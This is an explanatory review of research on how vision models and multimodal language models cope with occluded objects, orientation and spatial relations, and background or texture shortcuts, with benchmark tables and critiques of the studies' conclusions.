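The colour of an occluder can affect how well people recognise an object. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) covered half of each of 80 ImageNet photographs with horizontal stripes. The stripes were black, a colour from the object or a colour from the scene. In the human test, 165 people saw a striped picture for 150 milliseconds, then a clear picture, and said whether both showed the same kind of object. They were right 93.0% of the time without stripes, 87.4% with black ones, 87.1% with object colours and 85.5% with scene colours. Among the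 three kinds of stripe, only the difference between black and scene colours was statistically significant.

Older convolutional networks such as ResNet showed the opposite pattern, doing worst with black stripes and best with scene colours. PatchDrop's black squares may therefore exaggerate how badly these networks would cope with an occluder that blends in. Two transformers, ViT and MaxViT, did slightly worse with scene colours, as people did. A third, Swin, behaved more like the convolutional networks. These differences are small and were measured on 80 pictures.

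King and colleagues also trained models from scratch with Cutout, an augmentation that covers a random square of each training image. They filled the squares with either black or a colour from the image, then tested the models on clear images and on images with coloured squares.

| Training | ResNet-18, clear | ResNet-18, coloured squares | Small ViT, clear | Small ViT, coloured squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
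| No Cutout | 65.5% | 61.6% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Black squares | 66.6% | 62.3% | 41.7% | 38.5% |
| Coloured squares | 66.9% | 65.7% | 41.8% | 41.3% |

Training with black squares barely helped either model with coloured ones. Training with coloured squares removed most of the loss, but the test used the same kind of squares, so this doesn't show that the models would recognise objects partly hidden behind a tree or a suitcase.

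### Real objects in the way

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, tested models on real obstructions. They cropped objects of 23 classes from video frames, with each object labeled as unobstructed, up to half hidden or more than half hidden. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained models only on the unobstructed objects. Twenty people classified some of the same images, and the human score leaves out the two who did worst. In the table, Mixup is an augmentation that blends two training images, and CutMix is one that pastes part of one training image onto another.

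| | Unobstructed | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden | Total loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% | 17.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% | 17.9 |
| ViT-B | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% | 6.0 |
| DeiT-B | 84.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% | 11.9 |
| DeiT-B with CutMix | 88.6% | 83.2% | 73.4% | 15.2 |
| Swin-B | 91.8% | 82.6% | 74.4% | 17.4 |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% | 16.8 |
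| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% | 14.7 |

ResNet-50 fell to chance accuracy under PatchDrop, but when a real obstruction hides more than half of the object, it loses 17.4 points, the same as the Swin transformer. Swin is far more accurate at every level of occlusion, but it already has most of that lead on unobstructed objects. ViT-B loses the least, mainly because its accuracy on unobstructed objects is so low. Kassaw and colleagues found that accuracy fell at about the same rate for every model across the full test set, so accuracy on unobstructed objects predicted accuracy on obstructed ones well. Accuracy on standard images similarly predicts accuracy under other natural shifts.

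The best model comes within 3 points of people on the most heavily hidden objects. With only 184 images at each level, sampling error could explain that difference. The model and people also have the same error ratio, each making about 3.8 times as many mistakes when more than half of the object is hidden as when none of it is. But the near-tie partly reflects how the researchers chose the images. They removed small and blurred ones, and set the size and blur limits so that top models would score about 90% on unobstructed objects.

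CutMix and Mixup had little consistent effect. CutMix raised DeiT-B's accuracy by 4.4 points on unobstructed objects but by only 1.1 on those more than half hidden, and it lowered ResNeXt-50's accuracy at all three levels of occlusion. Architectures designed for occlusion have also had disappointing results. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that TDAPNet, a network that masks out occluded features, worked reliably on artificial occluders but not on real ones. CompositionalNet, which the same paper proposed, was the least accurate network in Kassaw and colleagues' comparison, scoring 44.0% on the most hidden objects.

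The form of the occluder may explain why transformers have a much larger advantage in PatchDrop than they do here. Kassaw and colleagues report that *diffuse* occluders, such as fences and leaves with the object visible through the holes, greatly reduce models' accuracy relative to people's, and that convolutional networks suffer most. Scattered black patches and stripes are both much like a fence. In King and colleagues' test, ViT-B/16 recognised 71 of the 80 objects under every colour of stripe, whereas ResNet-101 recognised 18. A single solid obstruction creates fewer false edges and leaves larger pieces of the object intact.

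Artificial occluders can still be useful for ranking models. Kassaw and colleagues ranked 14 models on real obstructions and on five artificial kinds: white, black, textured and noise-filled boxes, and pasted objects. They measured agreement between the six rankings with Friedman's Q, which has a maximum of 78 here, and found 71.0 (91% of the maximum) for objects up to half hidden and 65.5 (84%) for those more than half hidden. Solid boxes and pasted objects gave the rankings closest to those from real obstructions. Rankings can agree even when the losses differ in size, and some of the agreement arises because models that recognise objects better in general do better under every kind of occluder.

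Two bands of hidden area also don't show how accuracy changes as the hidden area grows from 50% to 90%. Photographs that could fill this gap are scarce. *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026) notes that heavily occluded objects are less common in two widely used photo datasets because they are hard to annotate by hand.

### LAION-C: objects almost completely covered

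Artificial images can hide much more of an object. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six distortions designed for models trained on web-scale collections, which already contain blur, noise and other common defects. Two of them cover the object. "Geometric Shapes" adds 150 to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles and stars to the picture, and "Stickers" adds 100 to 1,200 small squares cut from other photographs. At the mildest of five levels, the shapes hide 62% of the object on average and the stickers 66%. At the strongest, both hide more than 90%.

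The task was to choose among 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so guessing would score about 6%. People saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to answer. The scores below are averages over all five levels.

| | Geometric Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| EVA02-L | 76.4% | 40.6% |
| ViT-H, pretrained on LAION | 64.4% | 24.6% |
| ViT-L, pretrained as OpenAI's CLIP | 55.4% | 22.4% |
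| ConvNeXt-XXL, pretrained on LAION | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| BEiT-v2-L | 11.8% | 43.8% |
| BEiT-v2-B | 11.4% | 34.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| Best person | 40.4% | 35.7% |
| Average person | 34.3% | 29.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people. The scores on these two distortions support that, and EVA-G's lead is large. But the claim doesn't hold for web-scale models in general, because three of those in the table score below the average person on stickers. CLIP-style models also do relatively poorly on photographs that show only part of an object. The comparison also favours models, because each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the best person on each is the best of about six people, while the best model is the best of 58.

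Results don't consistently improve with training-set size. EVA-G, pretrained on about 30 million images, beats the ViT-H pretrained on 2 billion LAION pairs by 29 points on stickers. Li and colleagues suggest that masked image modelling may be the reason. This method, which MAE also uses, trains a model to fill in hidden patches, so it gives direct practice with missing information. But EVA-G also takes larger images, and it learned to predict the output of a CLIP encoder that had trained on far more data.

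BEiT-v2 was also trained to predict hidden patches, but only on ImageNet. It does well on stickers and very badly on shapes, so learning to predict hidden patches doesn't prepare a model for every occluder. The larger BEiT-v2-L gains 9.2 points over BEiT-v2-B on stickers and 0.4 on shapes. ConvNeXt-XXL, a convolutional network, comes close to the CLIP-trained ViT-L on both distortions, which suggests that the weakness of older convolutional networks isn't inherent to convolution.

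Li and colleagues think that models identify some almost invisible objects from bits of background between the stickers, so hiding an object can make models rely on its surroundings again. When the team fine-tuned the ViT-H on training images with the same distortions, its accuracy rose to about 90% on shapes and over 60% on stickers. The distorted images therefore still contain enough information for much higher scores, although the team suspects that the fine-tuned model relied on cues people wouldn't use. The accuracy claim holds for the best models even under heavy cover, but these scores can't show that the models recognise the object itself.

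### Judging what is hidden

A model can identify a bicycle from one wheel sticking out behind a van. To judge what is hidden, it has to infer that the van is in front, that the bicycle continues behind it, and what the covered part probably looks like. Psychologists call this last step *amodal completion*. Classification tests don't require it. On PatchDrop, for example, a model can do well by giving the blank areas almost no weight.

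In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in 22 multimodal language models with a benchmark called O-Bench. They started with photographs of unobstructed objects and added a generated object that might cover part of the original one, so they knew exactly what was hidden. The benchmark has 4,588 multiple-choice questions about 1,365 images. Each question names the object, so a model has to find it but doesn't have to identify it. One asks how many tyres a partly covered truck has, which requires counting the hidden ones too.

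| Task | Guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this object partly hidden by that one? | 50% | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Is this object partly hidden? | 50% | 76.7% | 96.7% |
| Which description fits the whole object? | 25% | 66.3% | 91.3% |
| Questions that require reasoning about the whole object | 25% | 51.1% | 84.0% |
| What share of the object is hidden? | 25% | 32.5% | 79.0% |
| Average | 35% | 62.2% | 89.6% |

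Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the 22 models. The human scores come from only three volunteers, who each answered a different set of 500 questions, but a 27-point difference is too large for that to explain. The best model was barely better than guessing at estimating the hidden share.

Larger models did better up to a point. In the InternVL3 family, the average rose from 44.7% at 8 billion parameters to 46.0% at 14 billion and 51.2% at 38 billion, but was 51.0% at 78 billion. The jump at 38 billion coincided with a change of vision encoder, from 300 million parameters to 6 billion, so the larger language model may not be the cause. Qwen2.5-VL shows a similar plateau, with 48.3% at 32 billion parameters and 47.1% at 72 billion. Reasoning at length before answering added about 5 points for each of the three models that Liu and colleagues tested with and without it.

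The models tended to miss occlusion rather than report it where there was none. Most of the open models failed to recognize more than half of the partly hidden objects as occluded, and when models misjudged how much of an object was hidden, they usually guessed too low. The 22 models' average accuracy at choosing the right description of the whole object fell from 57.3% when less than 20% of it was hidden to 36.8% when 40% or more was. Kassaw and colleagues' best classifier could still name 77% of objects that were more than half hidden.

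No O-Bench results seem to be available for 2026 frontier models, and the multimodal scores on LAION-C come from models released in 2024. Newer models may do much better on both benchmarks. If a robot using a 2025 model could name a bicycle half hidden behind a van, that would have been poor evidence that it could judge how far the bicycle extended behind the van.

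## Orientation and spatial relations in multimodal language models

A model has to ignore viewpoint to name a mug from every side, but it needs that information to say which way the handle points. Tests of objects in unusual poses only require the model to name the object. Multimodal language models answer questions in words, so researchers can ask them about the handle directly.

### Why captions reward names more than directions

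Captions usually name the objects in a picture but seldom mention which way they face. In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) found that LAION-2B contains little reliable data for learning spatial relations.

Suppose, for example, that an encoder represents a picture of a mug as c + h when the handle points left and c − h when it points right, where c is a vector of length 1 that means "mug" and h is a perpendicular vector of length 0.1. If the caption "a mug on a desk" has the vector c, its cosine similarity to either picture is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. Dropping h would raise the similarity to 1. The loss therefore slightly favors discarding the handle's direction unless some captions mention the handle.

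Augmentation can add to the problem. Perception Encoder's training recipe mirrors images at random, so a mug whose handle points left can appear with its handle pointing right under the same caption. This is harmless for naming mugs, but it trains the encoder to treat left and right as interchangeable, and it makes any caption that says "left" wrong half the time.

Models such as LLaVA give the language model a separate vector for each image patch, and these vectors may still contain information about direction that the image's summary vector has lost.

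### The first tests

Kamath and colleagues built a test called What'sUp from sets of photographs in which only the spatial relation changes, such as a dog under a table and the same dog on top of it. Knowing that dogs usually lie under tables doesn't help with the second picture. All 18 models they tested did poorly. A version of BLIP, an early model for images and text, came close to human accuracy on a standard set of questions about pictures but scored 56% on the new tests. Neither giving more weight to training captions with prepositions nor fine-tuning on similar examples solved the problem.

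Later models have largely closed the gap on this kind of question. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that show two objects from an ordinary viewpoint, including What'sUp, as "largely saturated". Researchers have moved on to questions about angles, several viewpoints and directions relative to the camera.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for the source of such errors in the vision encoder. It searched for pairs of images that have similar vectors in CLIP but different ones in DINOv2. People then inspected each pair and wrote questions about the visible differences. In the resulting test, MMVP, a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both images, so a model that can't tell them apart can't score by giving the same answer twice. All the multimodal models tested, including GPT-4V, did poorly.

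MMVP deliberately collects CLIP's worst cases, so it doesn't measure how common they are. Vectors can also be similar and still distinguishable. In the mug example, the two pictures have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but measuring the component along h distinguishes them every time.

*UniBench* (Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) has the subtitle "Visual reasoning requires rethinking vision-language beyond scaling". Later tests compare different sizes within one model family, which is a good way to check that claim.

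### DORI: which way an object faces

*Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) presents DORI, a test devoted to orientation. The March 2026 version has 33,656 multiple-choice questions about 13,652 images. Of the images, 37% are natural and the rest are simulated. Boxes mark each question's objects, so a model doesn't have to search a cluttered scene. Every question includes the option "Cannot be determined".

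DORI has seven tasks in four groups. Frontal alignment is about which way an object faces. Rotational transformation covers how an object must turn to face the camera, or how it has turned between two pictures. Relative orientation compares two objects, or two views of the same object. Canonical orientation is about whether the whole picture is flipped or rotated. Each task has coarse questions, such as whether a car faces the camera, and granular ones, such as the angle it stands at.

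These results are for an InternVL model with 30 billion parameters. The last column gives the score from random guessing on the granular questions.

| Task | Coarse | Granular | Granular, guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing towards or away from the camera | 72.1% | 33.9% | 25.5% |
| Facing left, right, towards or away | 46.6% | 50.0% | 19.8% |
| Turn needed to face the camera | 17.4% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
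| Turn about several axes between two pictures | 33.3% | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| Whether two objects face each other | 19.3% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Whether an object turned between two pictures | 90.1% | 35.0% | 20.3% |
| Whether the picture is the right way up | 8.3% | 22.2% | 16.0% |
| Average | 41.0% | 25.1% | 16.5% |

The model can often tell which way an object faces, but it does no better than guessing at working out how an object has turned or taking the viewpoint of another object. It scores 90.1% on detecting that an object has turned, but it could do this by noticing that two pictures differ, without knowing how the object is oriented in either.

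Guessing would score 34.8% on the coarse questions about whether a picture is the right way up. InternVL scored 8.3%, and Qwen3-32B, another open model, scored 7.0%. Scores that far below chance mean that the models consistently make the same mistake. They may call nearly every picture upright, which would usually be correct for web photographs but is often wrong on this test.

The newest proprietary models in the comparison are GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so DORI provides little evidence about the frontier models of late 2026. The averages below include several older models. OmniSpatial is a broader test of spatial reasoning.

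| Model | OmniSpatial | DORI, coarse | DORI, granular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | – | 51.5% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.0% | 49.9% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.8% | 40.2% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 19.0% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 40.3% | 29.9% | 13.2% |
| Random guessing | – | 25.7% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o had the best granular score of all the models Tasnim and colleagues tested, but its coarse score was below chance. Since it estimates angles comparatively well, its low coarse score probably has more to do with how it answers, for instance by choosing "Cannot be determined" too often, than with how well it can judge orientation. This makes GPT-4o doubtful proof of their claim that a model can be good at reasoning about scenes and bad at orientation. Its scored answers can also contradict its explanations. In one published example, it picked the correct letter for a chair that needed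 a turn of 180 degrees, but its explanation was that the answer could not be determined.

They also interpret the drop from coarse to granular scores as a sign that models rely on rough categories instead of geometry. The drop is partly due to granular questions having more options, which makes guessing less accurate. GPT-5-mini beats guessing by about 26 points on both kinds of question, and Qwen3-32B beats it by 18 points on coarse questions and 20 on granular ones. InternVL's results do fit their interpretation, since its lead over guessing falls from 15 points on coarse questions to 9 on granular ones.

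For a human baseline, 14 experts answered 50 questions of each type and scored up to 92%, while the best proprietary model scored about 20 points lower. These questions had only three options, so the 92% can't be compared with the averages in the table.

Models did better on people and animals than on furniture and containers. Tasnim and colleagues suspect a shortcut, because faces show which way a person is looking. But people also use faces this way, and a face is a reliable cue to orientation. Relying on it is a problem only if a model has learned nothing else, which would explain poor results on chairs.

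### Is the direction missing from the encoder?

If the vision encoder discards orientation, no language model that relies on it can answer these questions, however large. *Eyes Wide Shut?* and an earlier paper by DORI's developers suggested that the encoder was the cause. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper, 2026) tested that explanation with linear probes on the encoders of four models.

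Their procedure for a picture of a dog was as follows.

1. Rotate the picture in steps of one degree to make 180 versions, and crop each so that no blank corners show.
2. Give the original and each rotated version to the model, and record every number that its vision encoder outputs.
3. On 80% of the versions, fit one linear regression to predict the sine of the angle and another to predict the cosine. (Predicting the angle itself would treat 359 degrees and 1 degree as far apart.)
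4. Combine the two predictions into an angle for each of the remaining versions, and measure the error.

The average error for the dog picture was 0.7 degrees with LLaVA-OneVision's encoder and 1.3 degrees with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. It stayed below 3 degrees for every set of images, including sets in which only an object turned against a still background. The models' own answers were far worse. When asked how far the dog picture had turned, LLaVA-OneVision answered "90 degrees" for 149 of the 180 versions, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 142. On another set, LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, gave 58 valid answers, of which 16 were within 45 degrees of the correct angle, roughly what random guessing would achieve.

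The encoders evidently preserve some information about rotation. But the probe's task was easy, because Gopinath and colleagues trained and tested it on rotated versions of the same picture. For a test version at 47 degrees, the training set contains the version at 46 or 48 degrees about 96% of the time. With LLaVA-OneVision, the probe also had about 3.4 million numbers per example and only 144 examples to fit. It could succeed just by interpolating between nearly identical pictures, and a probe on the raw pixels might do almost as well.

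A language model needs something more general, because it has to recognise "turned by 47 degrees" for dogs, trains and objects it has never seen rotated. A probe trained on many objects and tested on new ones would show whether the encoder represents rotation in the same way across objects. The study's own probe became almost random at estimating the object's angle when the background was rotated too, which suggests that it had not found such a representation.

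They suggest that language models may fail to use the information because it is spread so thinly. They had to replace at least 540,000 of the numbers from LLaVA-OneVision's encoder to make the probe mistake one angle for another. Part of this spread comes from the probe, because they used ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so produces many small ones. The spread itself is also no great obstacle, since neural networks routinely add up thousands of small contributions.

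### Whether the answer depends on the picture

A probe might detect information that no later part of the model can use, or something that has little to do with the picture. Liao and colleagues tested the second possibility by replacing each picture with a grey rectangle and asking the same questions.

The study mainly tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about where one object lies relative to another from the camera's position. It fitted a probe to the internal vector from which the model produces its answer. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

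| Direction | Probe | Model, real picture | Model, grey picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The model relies on the picture to tell left from right and is mostly correct. Removing the picture makes no difference when the choice is between above and below. The model picked "above" for about 99% of the objects that were above and about 60% of those that were below, so it favours "above" in both cases.

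Liao and colleagues amplified the part of the model's internal vectors that encodes above and below, and accuracy rose from 59% to 79%. The same change raised accuracy almost as much, by 19 points, when grey pictures replaced the real ones. It had therefore strengthened a guess based on the words rather than recovered knowledge that the model had but wasn't using.

They conclude that the probe's 94% also reflects this bias. That doesn't quite follow. A constant preference for "above" contains no information about which objects are below, so the probe must rely on something that varies between questions. It could be using the objects' names, since lamps tend to be above rugs. It could also be using visual information that the model doesn't use in its answers. Refitting the probe with grey pictures would distinguish these cases, because it would stay accurate only if it relied on the names.

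Depth is the strangest of the three directions because the model scored well below chance with the picture but close to chance without it, so seeing the picture makes it less accurate. Replacing "front" and "back" with "closer to the camera" and "farther from the camera" left accuracy at 33%. The model seems to use a real depth cue in reverse.

Liao and colleagues report the same three patterns across 14 models from six families, ranging from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within families, the reversal for depth appears as models get larger. The larger models rely more on the picture when answering these depth questions, and this makes them wrong more often. The same models answer some other kinds of depth question correctly, so the problem is in how they connect depth to this kind of question.

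To test whether later parts of a model can use spatial information, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, changed that information inside ten models and watched the answers. Their questions asked which quarter of the picture contained an object. At a given layer, they averaged the internal vectors at the object's name separately for objects in each quarter, which gave four averages C. They then changed the vector for a new question to

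h + α(C_target − C_source),

where "source" is the object's real quarter, "target" is another one, and α is usually 5. If the model uses this information, its answer should move to the target quarter. As a control, they pushed the vector equally far in a random direction.

All ten models changed some answers as predicted. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the edit moved up to 16% more answers to the target than the random push did, and in Janus-Pro-7B up to 33% more. Edits in the first eight or so layers had almost no effect, although those layers already distinguish the quarters. Later parts of these models can therefore use spatial information, but finding it in a layer doesn't mean changing it there will affect the answer.

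The edits are five times larger than the natural difference between quarters, so they show what the models can respond to, which may be more than what they normally respond to. The test also measures only the model's preference for the next word. With one prompt, the edit moved 40% more of Janus-Pro's next-word preferences to the target than a random edit did, but steering had no effect on its accuracy when it wrote out full answers.

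Tasnim and colleagues trained a small set of added weights in Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 27,000 DORI examples, and the model's accuracy on 7,000 held-out questions rose by 37 to 43 points. Such a large gain from a small change suggests that much of the information needed to answer the questions was already available to the model, though some of the improvement may come from learning DORI's question formats.

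The connection between the encoder and the language model may also matter. In a separate comparison, the fine-tuned model averaged 70.7% on coarse questions with its original connection, 38.5% with a simple linear one, and 29.2% with a linear one that passed the output through a narrow layer. Tasnim and colleagues acknowledge that the original connection had an advantage because the model had been pretrained with it.

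### Comparing views from different cameras

Some tasks require a model to track where objects are relative to one another, regardless of the camera's position. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed models a series of pictures of a robot completing a task, then one picture from partway through, and asked what percentage of the task was done. This last picture came either from the same camera as the series or from a different one.

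The table shows how well each model put the pictures from a task in order of progress. The score is a rank correlation multiplied by 100.

| Model | Same camera | Different camera | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.0 | 28.9 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.9 | 26.7 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 72.9 | 29.4 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.9 | 50.7 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 35.0 | 30.9 | 4.1 |
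| Qwen3-VL-4B | 72.3 | 51.6 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.7 | 61.3 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.3 | 77.8 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 0.0 |

The smallest models' scores drop only a little when the camera changes because they do badly with either camera. From 3 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL gets much better with the same camera but hardly better with a different one. The extra size seems to have helped it match pictures that look alike. Only the 72-billion-parameter version improves clearly with a different camera, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B beats it with a ninth of the parameters.

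When the camera changed, GPT-5's ordering was no worse, but its average error in estimating the percentage completed rose from 14.6 to 20.5 on the paper's normalised scale. The test also measures how well a model judges progress, so a model could lose points by misunderstanding the task as well as by misreading the view.

### Size, spatial training and longer reasoning

Larger models have scored higher on some spatial tests. *MME-CC* (2025) includes 319 spatial questions about matching street views to satellite images, working out directions inside homes, and counting furniture across several photographs without counting any piece twice. Qwen2.5-VL scored 4.7% with 7 billion parameters, 9.0% with 32 billion and 12.5% with 72 billion. The best model, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, scored 30.6%, and people scored 95.8% on a sample. The models' scores are low partly because *MME-CC* excludes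 questions that were easy for leading models.

On DORI's coarse questions, by contrast, Qwen3 scored 44.3% with 8 billion parameters and 43.3% with 32 billion. Tasnim and colleagues make the stronger claim that architecture and tuning matter more than scale. One of their examples is a tuned DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters that beats an untuned one with 7 billion. Those two models differ in both tuning and size, so the Qwen3 comparison is better evidence about size.

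Qwen's scores on MME-CC and across cameras rise with model size, so UniBench's subtitle is too sweeping if it means that scale does nothing for spatial tasks. But the gains are uneven, and larger models did worse on the depth questions.

Training on spatial examples has produced larger gains than adding parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 45,000 examples of progress in robot tasks that don't appear in their test. Its score with a different camera rose from 28.9 to 88.8, nearly matching GPT-5 and far above the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Its average error across cameras was 15.2, lower than GPT-5's.

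It is less certain how far such training carries over to other spatial tasks. Tasnim and colleagues report that fine-tuning on DORI improved results on other tests by up to 27 points. The largest gain was in judging whether objects are parallel, where accuracy rose from 11.4% to 38.1%. DORI also trains models to compare the directions of two objects, which is a similar task. Of the other seven results, one rose by 12 points, one by 6, and five by 1 to 4. A robotics company with a specific task would probably gain more from examples of that task than from a larger model, but it couldn't assume that the robot had learned about orientation in general.

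The evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is mixed. The scores in *MME-CC* contradict its conclusion that reasoning models consistently do better on spatial questions. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 27.9%, ahead of the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro at 23.8%. The cleanest comparison is between the two modes of Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision, a ByteDance model that scored 22.0% with reasoning and 23.6% without.

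Structured reasoning helped some models compare views. Zhang and colleagues prompted models to find the most similar step in the series first and then judge whether the new picture came before or after it. When the new picture came from a different camera, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score from 50.7 to 77.1, but it lowered the model's same-camera score from 83.9 to 78.9. It made almost no difference to GPT-5 and lowered the cross-camera scores of the smallest Qwen models.

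Wang and Xu offer a possible reason why reasoning can fail to help. When they added "Let's think step by step" to their questions, editing the information at the object's name almost stopped changing the preferred answer in eight of the ten models. Asking the model to describe where it saw the object restored the effect in all ten. But they measured the preference for A, B, C or D immediately after the prompt, when a model told to think step by step isn't about to give a letter. In three models, they also let the model reason first and repeated the edit just before the answer, which again pushed the models towards the target. The spatial information could still influence the answer after the reasoning, so the first result is better evidence that its effect was delayed than that it was lost.

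## Do larger models drop shortcuts or use different ones?

A larger vision model may correctly label a dog in the sea and still treat the water as evidence for "seal". Its accuracy on such images rises whether it has stopped using the water or has become much better at recognising dogs. The difference matters when the dog is blurred or far away, because a model that still uses the water then has less evidence from the dog to outweigh it.

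As models grow, a cue such as the water can go one of three ways:

- Removal: the model stops using the cue.
- Replacement: the model stops using it but relies on another cue instead, such as a bucket of fish beside the animal.
- Outweighing: the model still uses the cue, but evidence from the object is now strong enough to win most of the time.

If a larger model has dropped the background shortcut, it recognises a dog in the sea as easily as a dog on grass, and blurring the dog lowers accuracy equally in both settings. If it has replaced that shortcut with one based on nearby objects, moving the dog to the sea still makes no difference, but putting a bucket of fish next to the dog does. If it still uses the background but gives more weight to the dog, moving a clear dog from grass to the sea lowers accuracy a little, and moving a blurred dog lowers it a lot.

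### An invented model

Suppose accuracy is Φ(a + b) when the background agrees with the object and Φ(a − b) when it conflicts, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a is the strength of the object evidence, and b is the weight of the background.

| Invented model | a | b | Background agrees | Background conflicts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0.8 | 96% | 58% | 38 |
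| Large, cue kept | 3 | 1.2 | almost 100% | 96% | 4 |
| The same, object evidence halved | 1.5 | 1.2 | almost 100% | 62% | 38 |
| Large, cue removed | 3 | 0 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 0 |
| The same, object evidence halved | 1.5 | 0 | 93% | 93% | 0 |

The large model that still uses the background cue has a gap of only 4 points, although it weights the background 50% more than the small model does. Halving its object evidence brings the gap back to 38 points. The model that dropped the cue also gets worse when the object is harder to see, but it still has no gap.

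Each of the two accuracies equals Φ(z) for some z. a is the average of the two z values, and b is half their difference. These estimates are imprecise when accuracy is near 100%. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% moves z from 3.1 to 3.7 but changes fewer than one answer in a thousand. A test with a few hundred clear photographs therefore can't measure how much weight a strong model gives the background. The test also has to make the object harder to recognise.

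### Shape against texture

The best-known conflict test combines the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A model's *shape bias* is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet often classified images by texture rather than shape when the two conflicted. Later networks relied more on shape. "Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters" (2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, compared with 20–30% for most earlier networks and about 96% for people.

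A higher shape bias doesn't necessarily mean that a model has dropped the texture cue, because the formula can't distinguish dropping the cue from outweighing it with shape. Suppose that, on 100 images, a small model gives 30 shape answers, 30 texture answers and 40 that match neither, while a larger model gives 60, 30 and 10. Shape bias rises from 50% to 67%, although texture misleads both models equally often. The formula also doesn't measure how well a model copes when texture is missing rather than misleading.

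In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) add that missing-texture test because conflict images can give too simple a picture of what a model relies on. They laid one of ten textures over each CIFAR-10 photograph and varied how often the texture matched the class in training. They then fitted probes on six frozen encoders, including DINOv2 and a CLIP-style model, and on raw pixels. These are the averages.

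| Texture matches class in training | Accuracy, matching texture | Accuracy, conflicting texture | Answers that follow the conflicting texture | Accuracy, texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |

The probes kept most of their ability to recognise the object even when the texture matched the correct class in three-quarters of the training images, but lost it when the texture always matched. In that case, accuracy was 35.6% on images without the texture and 11.4% on images whose texture matched a wrong class, so the probes had learned something about the objects that the texture then overrode. They had also learned less about the objects than probes trained with an uninformative texture, which scored 65.9%. Tsoy and Konstantinov's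 distinction between learning a cue and losing other features applies here too.

In another experiment, Park and colleagues trained two small networks from scratch. Networks that first saw uninformative textures scored 30.5% on conflicting images, while those whose early textures matched the class 75% of the time scored 8.8%. After one more pass through images in which texture reliably predicted the class, the first group fell to 4.7%, and after 48 passes every network followed the texture every time. This supports the idea that training data can remove a shortcut, but it also shows that later training can bring it back. The study doesn't compare model sizes, so ViT-22B's high shape bias could still be partly due to its size.

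### Written words

Web training can also teach models to use cues that older models, trained only on ImageNet's labels, had little reason to learn. A photograph of a shop sign often has a caption that repeats the words on the sign, so reading helps a CLIP-style model match the image to its caption. The same skill causes *typographic errors*, in which the model classifies an object by the words written on it. For example, it may classify a mug as a kettle if a note with the word "kettle" is taped to it.

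Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for such errors inside CLIP-style models. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, which approximates an encoder's output vector x as a weighted sum of a few reusable components,

x ≈ s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + a constant.

Each image may use at most 64 of 30,000 components. Ideally, each component corresponds to something recognisable, such as fur or a printed letter. The influence of component j is how much the image's match score with a class name falls when the component's value, sⱼ, is set to zero. Multiplying sⱼ by the slope of the match score with respect to sⱼ gives an estimate of this influence.

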